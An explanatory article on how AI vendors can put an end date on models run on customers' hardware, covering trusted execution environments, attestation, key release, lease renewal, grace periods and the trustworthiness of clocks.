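# Expiring decryption keys, lease renewal and trusted time for offline AI deployments

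## How can a vendor put an end date on a model that runs on someone else's computers?

A company that owns an AI model, the *vendor*, can let a customer, the *operator*, run the model on the operator's own computers and still limit how long the operator may use it. One way is to ship the model encrypted and release the decryption key for a fixed term, called a lease, to a program that the hardware shields from the operator. If no renewal arrives before the term ends, the program erases the key and the model stops. This is difficult because the computer that measures the term belongs to the operator, whom the design does not fully trust.

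The vendor wants to protect a file of numbers. Training an AI model sets these numbers, called its *weights*, and running the model (*inference*) means putting the user's input through long chains of multiplications with them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, puts the number of weights in the largest models between hundreds of billions and a few trillion. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Anyone who has the file in readable form and knows the order of the multiplications can run the model without the vendor's permission.

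### Why the model leaves the vendor's servers

Usually the vendor keeps the model's weights and customers send requests over the network, so the vendor can end a customer's access at any moment by refusing the next request.

Some customers cannot or will not accept that arrangement. NVIDIA, which sells hardware for running a vendor's model in-house, lists protection of sensitive data, less dependence on metered access and more predictable costs as reasons to do so. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reported that the Turkish bank Akbank runs Claude in a private data centre, partly to comply with local rules on where its data may be. Amazon Web Services (AWS) operates the machines in that offering. According to HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* (2026), a digest of a report by the Japanese site Gigazine, management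 and software updates go through an AWS region outside the customer's building, so the machines still have an outside connection.

An *air-gapped site* has no such line, so data gets in and out only on physical media or over a one-way link. FedScoop's *What outer space teaches federal agencies about secure AI infrastructure*, which reads as an opinion piece, points to classified networks, remote regions and places where an adversary may cut the connection. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open-source AI models on its own air-gapped servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, which cites reporting by The Information. This fits NVIDIA's remark in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* that on-premises requirements often leave firms with open models or models they built themselves.

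Owners of closed models are reluctant to hand over readable weights because the operator can copy the file and load it years later on a machine the vendor has never heard of. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, written for models whose weights OpenAI released publicly, acknowledges that after release the company cannot add safeguards or "revoke access". A contract can oblige the operator to delete the file on a given day, but the vendor cannot check that every copy is gone. Writing an end date into ordinary software that runs the model doesn't help either, since the operator can edit that software or load the weights into another program.

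So the operator must never hold readable weights, even while the model is running on the operator's machine. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that inference needs direct access to the weights' values. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but their paper judges it too immature for models of this size. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere, and the vendor can at best choose where.

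### Releasing the key to a program

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or alter. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the hardware encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. An administrator who copies the memory therefore gets only encrypted data. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that would let an administrator watch the program step by step.

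Isolation alone is not enough, because the vendor cannot see from a distance which program is running inside the TEE. The vendor also needs *attestation*, a hardware-signed statement identifying that program. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte, and signs it with a key that the operator cannot extract. A *key broker* is a service that checks such statements and then releases the *weight key*, which decrypts the weights.

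Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three roles: the owner of the model, the owner of the input data, and the provider of the computers. Each assumes that the other two may try to steal from it. One intended use is on-premises deployment "without sharing the model with the customer", where the customer often supplies both the data and the computers. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic reference design, together with the procedure in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, gives the following sequence.

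1. The vendor encrypts the weights and sends them to the operator by any convenient route, a download or a disk in the post. It also gives the key broker a policy, which lists the program fingerprints, firmware and hardware settings that the vendor accepts.
2. The operator starts the vendor's program inside a TEE. This program is a general-purpose loader and contains no secrets, because anyone can take it apart. It generates a fresh pair of keys: a public one, and a private one that never leaves the TEE.
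3. The verifier, the part of the system that examines attestations for the key broker, sends a *nonce*, a random number that it uses once.
4. The hardware produces signed evidence that covers the program's fingerprint, the state of the main processor and of the GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic), the nonce and the fresh public key.
5. The verifier checks the signatures, the fingerprints and the nonce. Unexpected firmware, stale evidence or a disabled security feature is enough for a refusal.
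6. The key broker encrypts the weight key with the fresh public key and sends it back. The message crosses the operator's network, and the operator may copy it, but only the private key inside that one TEE can open it.
7. The program recovers the weight key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and loads them into the GPUs. The model starts answering requests.

An open-source key broker that Ortiz presented in a set of slides follows the same pattern. The broker sends a nonce as the challenge, the client answers with evidence and a public key, and the broker returns the secret in encrypted form.

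The last step has a weak point because the weights must travel to the GPU, which is a separate chip. If the GPU has its own TEE, the program in the processor's TEE encrypts the weights again before sending them. On NVIDIA's chips, according to Red Hat (2026), dedicated hardware encrypts this traffic at full speed, and only the two TEEs have the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a fallback for GPUs without such support, in which the weights are sent unencrypted and other measures restrict who can reach the chip, but they say this is not airtight.

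The nonce in step 3 prevents the operator from reusing an old attestation. Suppose the operator recorded a genuine attestation last spring, has since tampered with the program, and now presents the recording. The signature is valid and the fingerprint matches, but the verifier rejects the recording because it contains last spring's nonce. Similarly, the fresh key pair lets the program detect old replies from the broker. If a reply decrypts with a private key that the program generated this morning and yields the right weight key, the broker must have sent it since this morning.

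The program's fingerprint is the part of the evidence that matters for an end date, because it covers the whole program, including any rule about when to stop. An operator who removes the rule changes the fingerprint, and the broker will not release the key. The vendor can therefore confirm, before the key is released, that the program receiving it contains the rule. If the operator has access to the source code and can rebuild the program into an identical file, it can also read the rule before signing the contract.

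But the vendor has to keep removing old versions from the policy's list of accepted programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks, in which someone runs a retired program with a known flaw that the policy still accepts. An attacker could do the same with a loader from before the vendor introduced the stopping rule.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider running the broker in the vendor's cloud account, on the vendor's own machine, or in a TEE alongside the model. An air-gapped model can't reach the first two unless someone carries the messages across by hand. In NVIDIA's procedure, the vendor places the keys and the release policy in a key management system on the operator's premises. That works offline, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic object to any broker that is controlled by someone other than the vendor and protected only by software policies, because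 its host has the technical means to decrypt the weights. A broker on the operator's site therefore needs its own hardware protection, and the vendor still needs a way to make it stop releasing keys at the end date.

### Why a key does not expire by itself

Write C for the encrypted weights, K for the weight key and D for the decryption procedure. The readable weights are then

W = D(K, C).

The decryption formula contains no date, so the same K and C give the same W today and in thirty years. Deriving the working key from both K and the current date would not enforce an end date, because a person who wants to decrypt next year can enter this year's date.

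Cryptographers have worked on a neighbouring problem with more success. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, asked how to encrypt a message so that nobody can read it until a set time has passed. Their first answer is a puzzle that takes a predictable amount of computing. The sender multiplies two large secret primes p and q to get n, estimates how many squarings modulo n the solver's computer can do per second (S), and multiplies by the desired delay in seconds (T) to get t = TS. The sender then picks a random number a and publishes the key K in disguise:

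K + a^(2^t) (mod n).

To recover the hidden key, the solver has to compute a^(2^t) modulo n. Without p and q, the fastest known method is to start with a and square it t times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding computers doesn't speed up the work. The sender knows p and q and can first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1), which leaves a much smaller exponent to compute with. For a solver that does a million squarings per second, a thirty-day lock requires about 2.6 trillion squarings, but the sender can create it in a moment.

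The delay is only approximate, because a faster chip solves the puzzle sooner and the thirty days begin only when someone starts computing. The puzzle can still enforce "not before" without a trusted party, but it can't enforce "not after", because once the solver finishes the last squaring and has K, K works indefinitely. The group set such a puzzle for the public in the 1990s. It has since been solved, and the solution can't be revoked. Rivest congratulated the solvers in his talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*.

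The second proposal in the 1996 paper relies on trusted agents, who publish a new secret at regular intervals, such as every hour. A message locked for a certain hour becomes readable when the agents publish the secrets for that hour. Each secret can be computed from the next one with a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, so the latest secret yields all the earlier ones. This is convenient for the paper's purpose, which is to make a message recoverable at the chosen time "(and at any later time)". It does not suit a vendor who wants an end date, because the model would remain readable after that date.

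I don't think a cleverer cryptographic puzzle could make a model expire. A puzzle can delay access until a set date because the user lacks something they need until then. Ending access on a set date would mean taking away something the user already has, and no computation on the vendor's own computers can erase data from the memory of someone else's.

A key broker that stops releasing keys on 1 June enforces a "not after" date, but only against anyone who has not requested the key by then. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a broker changes the condition for decrypting from "knowing the key" to having authorisation under a policy. This is true only until the broker releases the key. After that, the program in the TEE has the key, and changing the broker's policy does not affect the copy in its memory.

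The protected program therefore has to enforce the expiry by erasing both the weight key and the readable weights when the term ends. A running model needs the weight key only once, at loading, so if the program erased only the key, it would go on answering from the weights in GPU memory until the next restart. If the key remained, the program could decrypt the weights from the disk again a few minutes after erasing them. The program must also erase the private key from step 2, because the operator may have kept a copy of the broker's reply, which that private key could decrypt again.

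The encrypted weights can stay on the operator's disk. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of a long-term risk that a thief can store the weights and wait for someone to compromise the broker or find a way to break the encryption.

Rivest and colleagues remarked that their trusted agent was simple enough to build into a small tamper-proof device. A TEE with a stopping rule is a device of that kind on the operator's premises, but it does the opposite job, because it has the secret from the start and must erase it on time.

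### What the operator controls

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker with complete control over everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage. If the attacker is the operator of a leased model, four parts of that control matter. The operator controls the operating system, which starts and pauses the program, passes its messages along and ordinarily supplies the time of day. The operator can also drop, delay or store any network message, cut the power to wipe the program's working memory and restart it, and set the machine's date back. The reasoning assumes that the operator has not broken the hardware itself, whether by physical attack, by side channels (working out secrets from traces such as timing) or by stealing the key that signs attestations.

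NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the other parties trust the operator for availability and that the technology does not protect it. The operator can delete the program, block the network or refuse to run the model. This is a serious gap in most settings, but a vendor enforcing an end date can accept it, because the vendor is worried about the model running too long and an operator who shuts it down early mostly harms itself.

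An operator who controls the network will block a vendor's stop command, and the program cannot distinguish a blocked command from one that was never sent. The program therefore has to stop unless a fresh message from the vendor extends its permission, so blocking messages does not help the operator keep it running.

With *expiry*, the vendor fixes the term when it releases the key, and permission then lapses without further action. With *revocation*, the vendor withdraws permission at a time it chooses, perhaps because the customer has stopped paying or has misused the model. If the operator cooperates, it passes on the stop command and the model stops the same day. If the operator refuses, the vendor can only decline the next renewal and wait. For example, if the program received a thirty-day lease on 1 March and the vendor decides to revoke permission on 5 March, the model can run until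 31 March, 26 days after the decision.

Expiry can also stop the model for operators who still have permission to run it, for example when a courier is late with the renewal or a network fails for a week. Vendors can make this less likely with early renewals and a grace period, but these also let an operator who has lost permission run the model for longer.

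## How do leases, heartbeats and grace periods work?

Leases come from research on file servers. A workstation can save time by keeping copies of files it fetches over a network, but it then has to find out whether the originals have changed. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed that the server issue each copy with a lease, which lets the workstation rely on that copy for a fixed term.

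Their example is a workstation that fetches the typesetting program LaTeX with a ten-second lease. If it needs the program again five seconds later, it uses its copy without asking the server, but after ten seconds it has to ask. When someone installs a new version of LaTeX, the server waits until every leaseholder has agreed to the change or its lease has run out. A workstation that has crashed or lost its connection can therefore delay the change by at most ten seconds.

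Most earlier systems either checked with the server every time or handed out copies with no time limit. The later version of the Andrew file system handed out copies this way and relied on the server to notify workstations of changes. If the server couldn't reach a workstation, it made the change anyway, and the workstation might use an outdated file until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. A vendor who relies on sending a stop command has the same problem, and the operator can deliberately break the connection.

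Gray and Cheriton also described something close to revocation for files that many workstations read and hardly anyone changes. Their server regularly broadcasts an extension of all the leases on these files. To replace a file, the server leaves it out of the broadcast and waits for the old leases to expire, without having to contact anyone. *FaTLease* (Hupfeld, Kolbeck and colleagues, 2008) uses leases to decide which of several servers is in charge of a file. If that server fails, the system relies on the lease's "built-in timeout as a revocation mechanism".

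### The program's lease has to end first

Gray and Cheriton's leases work if computers crash or messages get lost, but they assume that nobody tampers with the clocks. *T-LEASE* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) adapts leases to TEEs on machines whose owner may cheat. Its safety rule is that the lease period counted by the granter must include the whole period counted by the holder. So whenever the program treats its lease as valid, the lease must also be valid in the vendor's records.

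If the rule holds, the vendor knows that the model has stopped once its records show that the lease has ended, and can then issue the licence for another machine without two copies running at once. Trach and colleagues mention using leases this way to limit how many protected programs run at the same time.

Messages take time, so the rule needs some care. Gray and Cheriton's server starts counting when it grants the lease, and the holder can use only what is left when the reply arrives:

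t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε).

Here t_s is the lease term at the server, t_c the term the holder can use, m_prop the travel time of a message, m_proc the time each computer takes to process it, and ε an allowance for differences between the clocks. The holder has to estimate how long the reply took to arrive, and an operator who controls the network can make that estimate wrong.

Trach and colleagues avoid the estimate by having the lease holder count from when it sends its request. Suppose the program requests a ten-second lease at 12:00:00, the vendor's server grants it at 12:00:02 and the reply arrives at 12:00:04. The program stops at 12:00:10, while the server counts the lease as valid until 12:00:12. A slower network shortens the program's usable time, but the program never runs past the expiry time in the vendor's records.

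Gray and Cheriton point out that a holder whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease that has ended, whereas a fast clock only makes it renew too early. Trach and colleagues used a program to check every possible state of a small model of their protocol. The rule held when an attacker could speed up or slow down the clocks by 50%, provided that the granter counted a term three times as long as the holder's. At half speed, the holder's clock takes 48 real hours to count 24, and in that time a granter's clock running at one and a half times normal speed counts 72, three times as many. A vendor can trust its own clock, which reduces the factor to two, but the operator could still stretch a 24-hour lease to 48 hours. The vendor therefore needs a way to measure elapsed time that the operator cannot slow down.

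### One renewal cycle

For example, a model server might receive a 24-hour lease together with the weight key, then renew the lease every eight hours. A renewal cycle that combines the nonce check with Trach and colleagues' way of counting could go as follows.

1. Eight hours after the last renewal, the program generates a nonce, notes the time s on its own clock and sends a request to the vendor's server. The request contains the lease's number, the nonce and a fresh attestation.
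2. The server checks the attestation against the current list of accepted programs. It also looks up whether the vendor still wants this operator to have the model.
3. If both checks succeed, the server records the renewal and signs a reply with the lease's number, the same nonce and the new term of 24 hours.
4. The program checks the signature with the vendor's public key. This key is part of the program's code, so an operator who swaps it for another changes the program's fingerprint. The program also checks that the nonce is the one it has just sent.
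5. The program sets the new end of the lease to s + 24 hours. The old lease still had 16 hours left, so the users don't notice anything.
6. If no valid reply arrives, the end of the lease stays where it was. The program tries again every few minutes, with a new nonce and a new s each time, until it gets a valid reply or reaches the end.

This regular exchange is the *heartbeat*. The reply doesn't need to contain the weight key, because the program already has it. It gives the term as a duration instead of a date, so a running program doesn't need to know what day it is. Gray and Cheriton consider a duration sufficient as long as the clocks drift apart by no more than a known amount.

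The nonce stops an operator from reusing an old signed reply. Counting from s, the time of the request, stops the operator from gaining extra running time by delaying a new one. Suppose the server approves the request at hour 8 and the operator holds back the reply until hour 23. If the program counted from the arrival of the reply, it would run until hour 47, which is 39 hours after the vendor's approval. Because it counts from the request, it stops at hour 32 whenever the reply arrives.

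The program also has to compare its clock with the end of the lease before it accepts a request and again before it sends the answer. An operator might still freeze the program just after a successful check and resume it a day later. Trach and colleagues solve this with a feature of some Intel processors that undoes a group of steps if anything interrupts them, so the program either both checks the lease and delivers its result or does neither. They had databases in mind, where a single late answer can corrupt the records. For a leased model, one late answer does little harm, as long as the program checks the lease again before it starts the next request.

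### Shutting the model down

When the lease ends, the program stops accepting new requests, then finishes or cuts off the answers in progress. It then erases the weight key and the private key it used to receive the weight key. Finally, it clears the GPU memory, including the decrypted weights and any intermediate results.

The program has to limit the time for finishing answers, or an operator who expects the shutdown could submit a huge task and keep the model running for weeks. If the program allows ten minutes, it should stop accepting new requests ten minutes before the lease ends. If it accepts requests until the lease ends, the ten minutes add to the revocation delay.

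Erasing memory can fail because a compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, may remove a command that overwrites data the program never reads again, treating it as useless. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a system called PKUS. Owners of specialist knowledge put it into adapters, which are small add-ons for a language model. The adapters run inside TEEs, while the main model runs on an ordinary GPU. The program in each TEE contains an erasure routine that overwrites every area that may hold adapters, access rules or intermediate results, and it is written so that the compiler cannot remove it. The routine is part of the program's fingerprint, so an owner can check that it is there before sending an adapter.

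After the erasure, the TEE produces a final attestation with a marker confirming it, and the owner receives a copy. If the marker never arrives, Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that the erasure did not complete. A vendor could use the same kind of receipt, but a full model is spread across the memory of many GPUs, and the program would have to clear each one.

Erasure in PKUS begins with a signed request from the owner, which the operator's computer delivers. An operator who wants to keep the adapter can drop the request. The owner then notices that the receipt is missing but can't do anything about the adapter in the TEE. PKUS also lets owners set an expiry time for a client's permission to use an adapter. For a model that the operator may try to keep, the end of the lease has to trigger erasure without a request from the owner.

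### How long a withdrawn model keeps running

Let T be the term of each lease, R the renewal interval (the time between renewals when everything works), and G the grace period, during which the model keeps running after its lease has ended. Assume that an uncooperative operator blocks any message that would stop the model early, and ignore the seconds that messages take.

Suppose the last successful renewal took place at time 0. Without another one, the model stops at time T + G. The next renewal is due at time R. If the vendor decides to withdraw permission at some time x between 0 and R, it refuses every renewal from then on, and the revocation delay is

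T + G − x.

The delay is longest, at T + G, if the vendor decides just after granting a renewal, when x is 0. If the decision falls at a random moment, x is R/2 on average, so the average delay is T − R/2 + G.

The same three numbers determine which network failures the model survives. An outage is most dangerous when it begins just before a renewal is due, because the current lease then has the least time left. At that point the program has T − R + G to renew the lease, so it survives any shorter outage if it retries often. A program that tries only every eight hours could miss a connection that returns for an hour.

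For a connected site with T = 24 hours, R = 8 hours and no grace period, the longest delay is 24 hours, the average delay is 20 hours, and the model keeps running through any outage of up to 16 hours. The table compares these settings with some alternatives.

| Term T | Renewal interval R | Grace period G | Longest delay | Average delay | Outage always survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 h | 8 h | 0 | 24 h | 20 h | 16 h |
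| 24 h | 1 h | 0 | 24 h | 23.5 h | 23 h |
| 17 h | 1 h | 0 | 17 h | 16.5 h | 16 h |
| 24 h | 8 h | 24 h | 48 h | 44 h | 40 h |

The longest delay exceeds the outage allowance by R. If the vendor promises that the model will survive a 16-hour outage, a revoked operator can keep it running for at least 16 hours, whatever the values of T, R and G. The vendor can reduce the excess only by renewing more often. Hourly renewal with a 17-hour lease gives the same outage allowance as the first row and cuts the longest delay from 24 hours to 17.

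Renewing hourly while keeping the 24-hour term increases the average delay, as the second row shows, because a program that renews every hour nearly always has a fresh lease. In exchange, the service is more robust. Some systems make this trade-off deliberately. FaRM, a storage system that Trach and colleagues partly rebuilt, renews after a fifth of the term, so it can survive a failure lasting four fifths of the term.

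The outage allowance also has to cover failures on the vendor's side. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) discusses chips that work only with a valid licence. It recommends that licences last long enough, for example days, to allow time to restore contact by another route if the chips lose their connection to the licensing service. Its emergency routes include satellite links and hand-carried storage devices.

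Leases also depend on the key that signs them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that whoever steals such a key can issue unlimited licences, and that if an attacker destroys every copy, the chips stop permanently. It recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate before anyone can sign. If the signing key for a leased model is lost, every deployment stops when its current lease ends, unless the vendor has built a second key into the program.

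### Why silence has to count as refusal

When the vendor refuses a renewal, its server can send a signed refusal, and the program could shut down as soon as the refusal arrives. If the operator lets the message through, the revocation delay is at most R and on average R/2, or eight hours and four hours in the 24-hour example.

An operator who wants to keep the model will block the vendor's refusal to renew, just as it would block a stop command. The program then receives no valid reply to its renewal request, which is also what happens when an excavator cuts the cable. Whatever rule the designer writes, the program will respond the same way in both cases. If it is allowed to run indefinitely after a cable break, it will also do so after a revocation.

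More evidence doesn't help, because it would have to arrive over the same network. The operator can block any other servers the program contacts to test the connection, and can invent an explanation if the program asks for one. Only a fresh signed approval reliably shows that the program may continue, because the operator cannot forge it.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* for AI chips that need an operating licence. They call refusal to renew a time-limited licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, since the chip's owner can block any stop signal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a hardware version designed by Petrie, with thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and works as a deadman's switch, like the pedal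 a train driver has to keep pressing.

The chip and the leased program therefore both stop by default. Grace periods are meant to make this less harsh on honest operators with bad connections.

### What to do when a renewal is late

A contract can limit the grace period to genuine outages, but the software can't enforce that limit because it can't distinguish an outage from a deliberately blocked connection. An operator whose access has been revoked can therefore get the full grace period by blocking the server's refusal to renew.

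Against an uncooperative operator, a 24-hour lease with a 24-hour grace period is equivalent to a 48-hour lease with no grace period, unless the program behaves differently during the grace period. With renewals every eight hours, both give a longest delay of 48 hours, an average delay of 44 hours and an outage allowance of 40 hours.

The strictest policy is to set G to zero, so the model stops when its lease expires. This gives the shortest delay for a given T and R and is the easiest rule to check in the source code. But it can also interrupt service for operators who have done nothing wrong. In the 24-hour example, a paying customer's model shuts down if the network fails just before a renewal and stays down for 17 hours.

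Alternatively, the program might reduce its service until a renewal arrives, by answering fewer requests per hour or serving only a few named users. Petrie and colleagues discuss a similar idea for chips, which they call a baseline ruleset. A chip without a valid licence could still perform some basic computations, such as small workloads or ones that an authority has approved in advance. They compare this to a bill of rights because it limits the power of licence issuers over chip owners.

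That concern also applies to leased models. An operator that has built a hospital's paperwork around a leased model depends on the vendor's signature every day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, because the ability to do so would create a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states will find unacceptable. A government that runs a foreign vendor's model might well share that worry, and a guaranteed minimum service would ease it.

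But reduced service is a weak form of revocation. Petrie and colleagues admit that a baseline ruleset is hard to correct later, because nobody can reliably force users to install an update. They also warn that people may discover how dangerous a model is only long after its irrevocable approval. With a leased model, the readable weights stay in GPU memory while reduced service lasts, so an attacker who later finds a flaw in the TEE can still steal them. A slower model also still answers harmful requests, so reduced service does little to stop misuse, though it does put pressure on customers who haven't paid.

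The mildest policy is to show a warning and keep running. This does not enforce an end date, because G in the formulas has no limit and so the revocation delay has none either. A warning can still remind an operator who has forgotten to renew, and a log of warnings may help the vendor in a contract dispute.

A vendor can combine these policies, for example by warning the operator at the first missed renewal, reducing service when the lease ends, and stopping the model when the grace period ends. The longest delay is still T + G, but an operator who has lost permission gets only limited service during G. For a model that could do serious damage in the wrong hands, G should be short, and the model should always stop completely when it ends.

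### A lease manager on the customer's machine

Kumar, Panda and Sarangi (2022) built *SecureLease*, a lease system for ordinary commercial software, and measured its overhead. An attacker can defeat a conventional licence check by running the software on a simulated processor and forcing it to skip the check or ignore the result, which the paper illustrates with the database program MySQL. Moving only the check into a TEE doesn't help, because the software outside it can still ignore the result. SecureLease therefore also moves in a function that the software can't do without, and this function won't run without a lease. In MySQL, it is the function that interprets users' queries. In a leased AI model, the weights have this role.

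SecureLease uses SGX, Intel's technology for running selected parts of a program in a TEE, and consists of three components.

- SL-Remote is a server that the software's vendor trusts. It keeps the records of all licences and hands out leases.
- SL-Local runs in a TEE on the customer's machine and keeps a store of leases for all the protected software there.
- SL-Manager is the licence check inside each protected piece of software.

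When a user starts a protected function, SL-Manager requests permission from SL-Local. If SL-Local has a valid lease, it reduces the lease's counter by one and grants permission without contacting anyone. If it has none, it sends the licence to SL-Remote and requests a new lease. The counter can represent a number of uses or days, so in a 30-day trial SecureLease would change it once a day. But Kumar and colleagues don't say which clock SL-Local uses to determine that a day has passed, so it is unclear how the design would enforce a time limit against an operator who sets the date back.

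If SL-Local crashes, SL-Remote treats all leases on that machine as used up, because otherwise a customer could crash SL-Local after each use and get the count back. To limit the uses lost in a crash, SL-Remote hands out only part of a licence at a time. In the tests it started from a quarter of each machine's share, which would be 250 uses for a licence of 1,000 on a single reliable machine.

The amount also depends on the network. SL-Remote divides it by a reliability score between 0 and 1, so a machine whose connection scores 0.5 would receive 500 uses instead of 250, before a further adjustment that limits expected losses. This is the same trade-off between outages and revocation, measured in uses instead of hours. Kumar and colleagues write that revoking a licence means setting its counter to zero. But a customer who blocks the message to do so can use up what is left on the counter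 in SL-Local. A customer who expects to lose permission might also drop some of its own network traffic to look unreliable and receive a larger allotment.

A local store is worthwhile for software that checks its licence constantly, because remote attestation is slow. In the experiments, a remote attestation took three to four seconds, while some of the test programs made between 10,000 and 500,000 licence checks in less than a minute. SecureLease needed about 99% fewer remote attestations than F-LaaS, an earlier system, and was 66.34% faster on average.

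Across 11 test programs, the versions protected by SecureLease were 41.82% slower on average than the unprotected ones. Kumar and colleagues give this as SecureLease's overhead in their conclusion, but it comes from a test without attestations, so it reflects the slowdown from moving functions into SGX, not from the leases. The comparable figure for Glamdring, a competing method of splitting programs between SGX and the rest of the machine, was 72.08%. With lease checks included, SecureLease's advantage over Glamdring shrank from 32.62% to 19.55%.

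These slowdowns don't carry over to a large AI model. Kumar and colleagues used a desktop processor with 128 megabytes of protected memory and tested programs such as graph searches and small matrix multiplications, but no language model. The attestation time is more informative. At four seconds per attestation, a model server that renews every eight hours would spend about 12 seconds a day on attestations, and one that renews every hour about a minute and a half. The server can keep answering requests during that time. Where there is a network, the vendor therefore has little reason to choose a long lease to save time on checks. The deciding factor is how long an outage the operator has to survive.

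## Which clock can the protected program trust while it is running?

In the renewal cycle above, the program stops 24 hours after s, the time it sent its last successful request. It measures both s and the 24 hours with the clock on the operator's machine, so the rule is only as reliable as that clock.

### Elapsed time is enough for a running program

*Interval time* is the time elapsed since some event, such as the start of the machine. *Calendar time* is the actual date and hour. A lease that the vendor states as a duration needs only interval time. If the machine had been on for 1,000,000 seconds when the program sent its request, a 24-hour lease ends at 1,086,400 seconds.

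This works until the program restarts. A restart wipes the program's memory, including s, and allows other attacks. A licence that runs "until 1 June" also needs calendar time, which a site with no network has to get from outside.

Interval time also has the advantage of depending on fewer parts. *SoK*, a survey of clock security (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), describes how an ordinary computer keeps time. A quartz crystal produces a regular signal, and a hardware counter counts its cycles from power-on. The operating system converts the cycles into seconds and adds a date from the network. To measure an interval, the program needs the counter and the conversion, but not the date.

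Quartz clocks drift slightly, mostly because the crystal's frequency changes with temperature. A clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day, or 52 seconds over a 30-day lease and 10.5 minutes over a year. NTP, the usual protocol for setting clocks over the internet, tolerates 15 parts per million, or 1.3 seconds a day, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025). Nasrullah and Anwar say the cheap crystals in low-end devices can be off by several minutes a day. Even at three minutes a day, a 30-day lease would overrun by only an hour and a half, which is acceptable to a vendor who already accepts a revocation delay of weeks.

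Tampering is a different matter. If a clock runs at r times its proper speed, a lease with term T lasts

T / r

in real time. Honest drift of 20 parts per million means that r is 0.99998 at worst. An operator who can stop the clock has no end date at all.

### Value, rate and delay

An operator can tamper with a running clock by changing its value, changing its rate or delaying a reading.

An operator can try to extend the lease by setting the clock back. The program can catch a crude attempt if it remembers the highest reading so far and treats anything lower as an attack. This doesn't catch an operator who pauses the program for a week and then returns the clock to roughly its reading when the pause began. The model does no work during the pause, but the lease now ends a week later than the vendor's records show. An operator could pause the program every night, hide each pause, and spread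 30 days of running time over two months.

Changing the rate makes r smaller. The readings still go up, so the check against the highest earlier reading doesn't detect this. The program needs to compare the clock with a second reference that the operator can't slow down along with it.

The third method, delaying the clock's reply, works even if the clock is accurate. Suppose a security chip in the machine keeps correct time and signs every reading. The program asks for a reading on day 10 of a 30-day lease. The chip signs "day 10", but the reply passes through the operating system, and the operator holds it back until day 40. The signature is genuine, and a nonce would match too, because the chip made the reading after the request. The program can't tell how long ago it sent the request, so it can't detect the delay.

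When the reply arrives, the program knows that at least ten days have passed since the lease began. To rely on the lease, it must know that no more than 30 days have passed. So a reading that the operator can delay may prove that a lease has expired, but not that it is still valid. Trach and colleagues reach this conclusion for every timer that a program can read only through the operating system.

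### Who can change which clock

The *operating-system clock* is the worst candidate. It has an interface for setting the time, because synchronisation software needs one, and Nasrullah and Anwar point out that anyone with administrator rights can use it. The operator of a leased deployment has those rights.

The *time-stamp counter* (TSC) is a counter inside the processor that goes up at a constant rate on recent Intel chips, even if the processor speeds up or slows down. Under the first version of Intel's SGX, the protected part of a program had to ask the operating system for the reading. The second version lets it read the counter directly, so the reading can't be delayed on its way to the program. But the operating system can still change the counter's value. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical computer, can also add an offset to what a virtual machine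 reads, or scale it so that time seems to pass more slowly. Processor makers added these controls for legitimate uses, such as moving a virtual machine to another computer.

RISC-V chips have a similar counter. In *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), protected programs use it to learn how many ticks have passed since the device last started. Any firmware with the highest privilege can set that counter, so the program has to trust the firmware instead of the operating system. The paper's toolkit also offers a second clock that counts ticks only while the protected program is executing. That clock would suit billing for processor time but not a lease, because it stops whenever the operator pauses the program.

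The *battery-backed clock* on the main board keeps the date while the machine is off. *Aurora* (2018) gives protected programs access to it. Because a malicious operating system can control this clock and other hardware timers, Aurora also compares several of those timers against each other and treats it as an attack if any of them goes backwards. According to Trach and colleagues, Aurora reads the clock through a special firmware mode that suspends the running application, so each reading is slow, and here too the program has to trust the firmware.

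A *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) is a security component with its own keys and clock, either a separate chip or part of the machine's firmware. The operating system can't set the TPM's clock back, and the TPM can sign its readings, but the readings pass through the operating system, so the operator can delay them. Bettinger and colleagues warn that whoever owns the TPM can configure its clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the slowest setting, r is 0.675 and a 30-day lease lasts more than 44 days.

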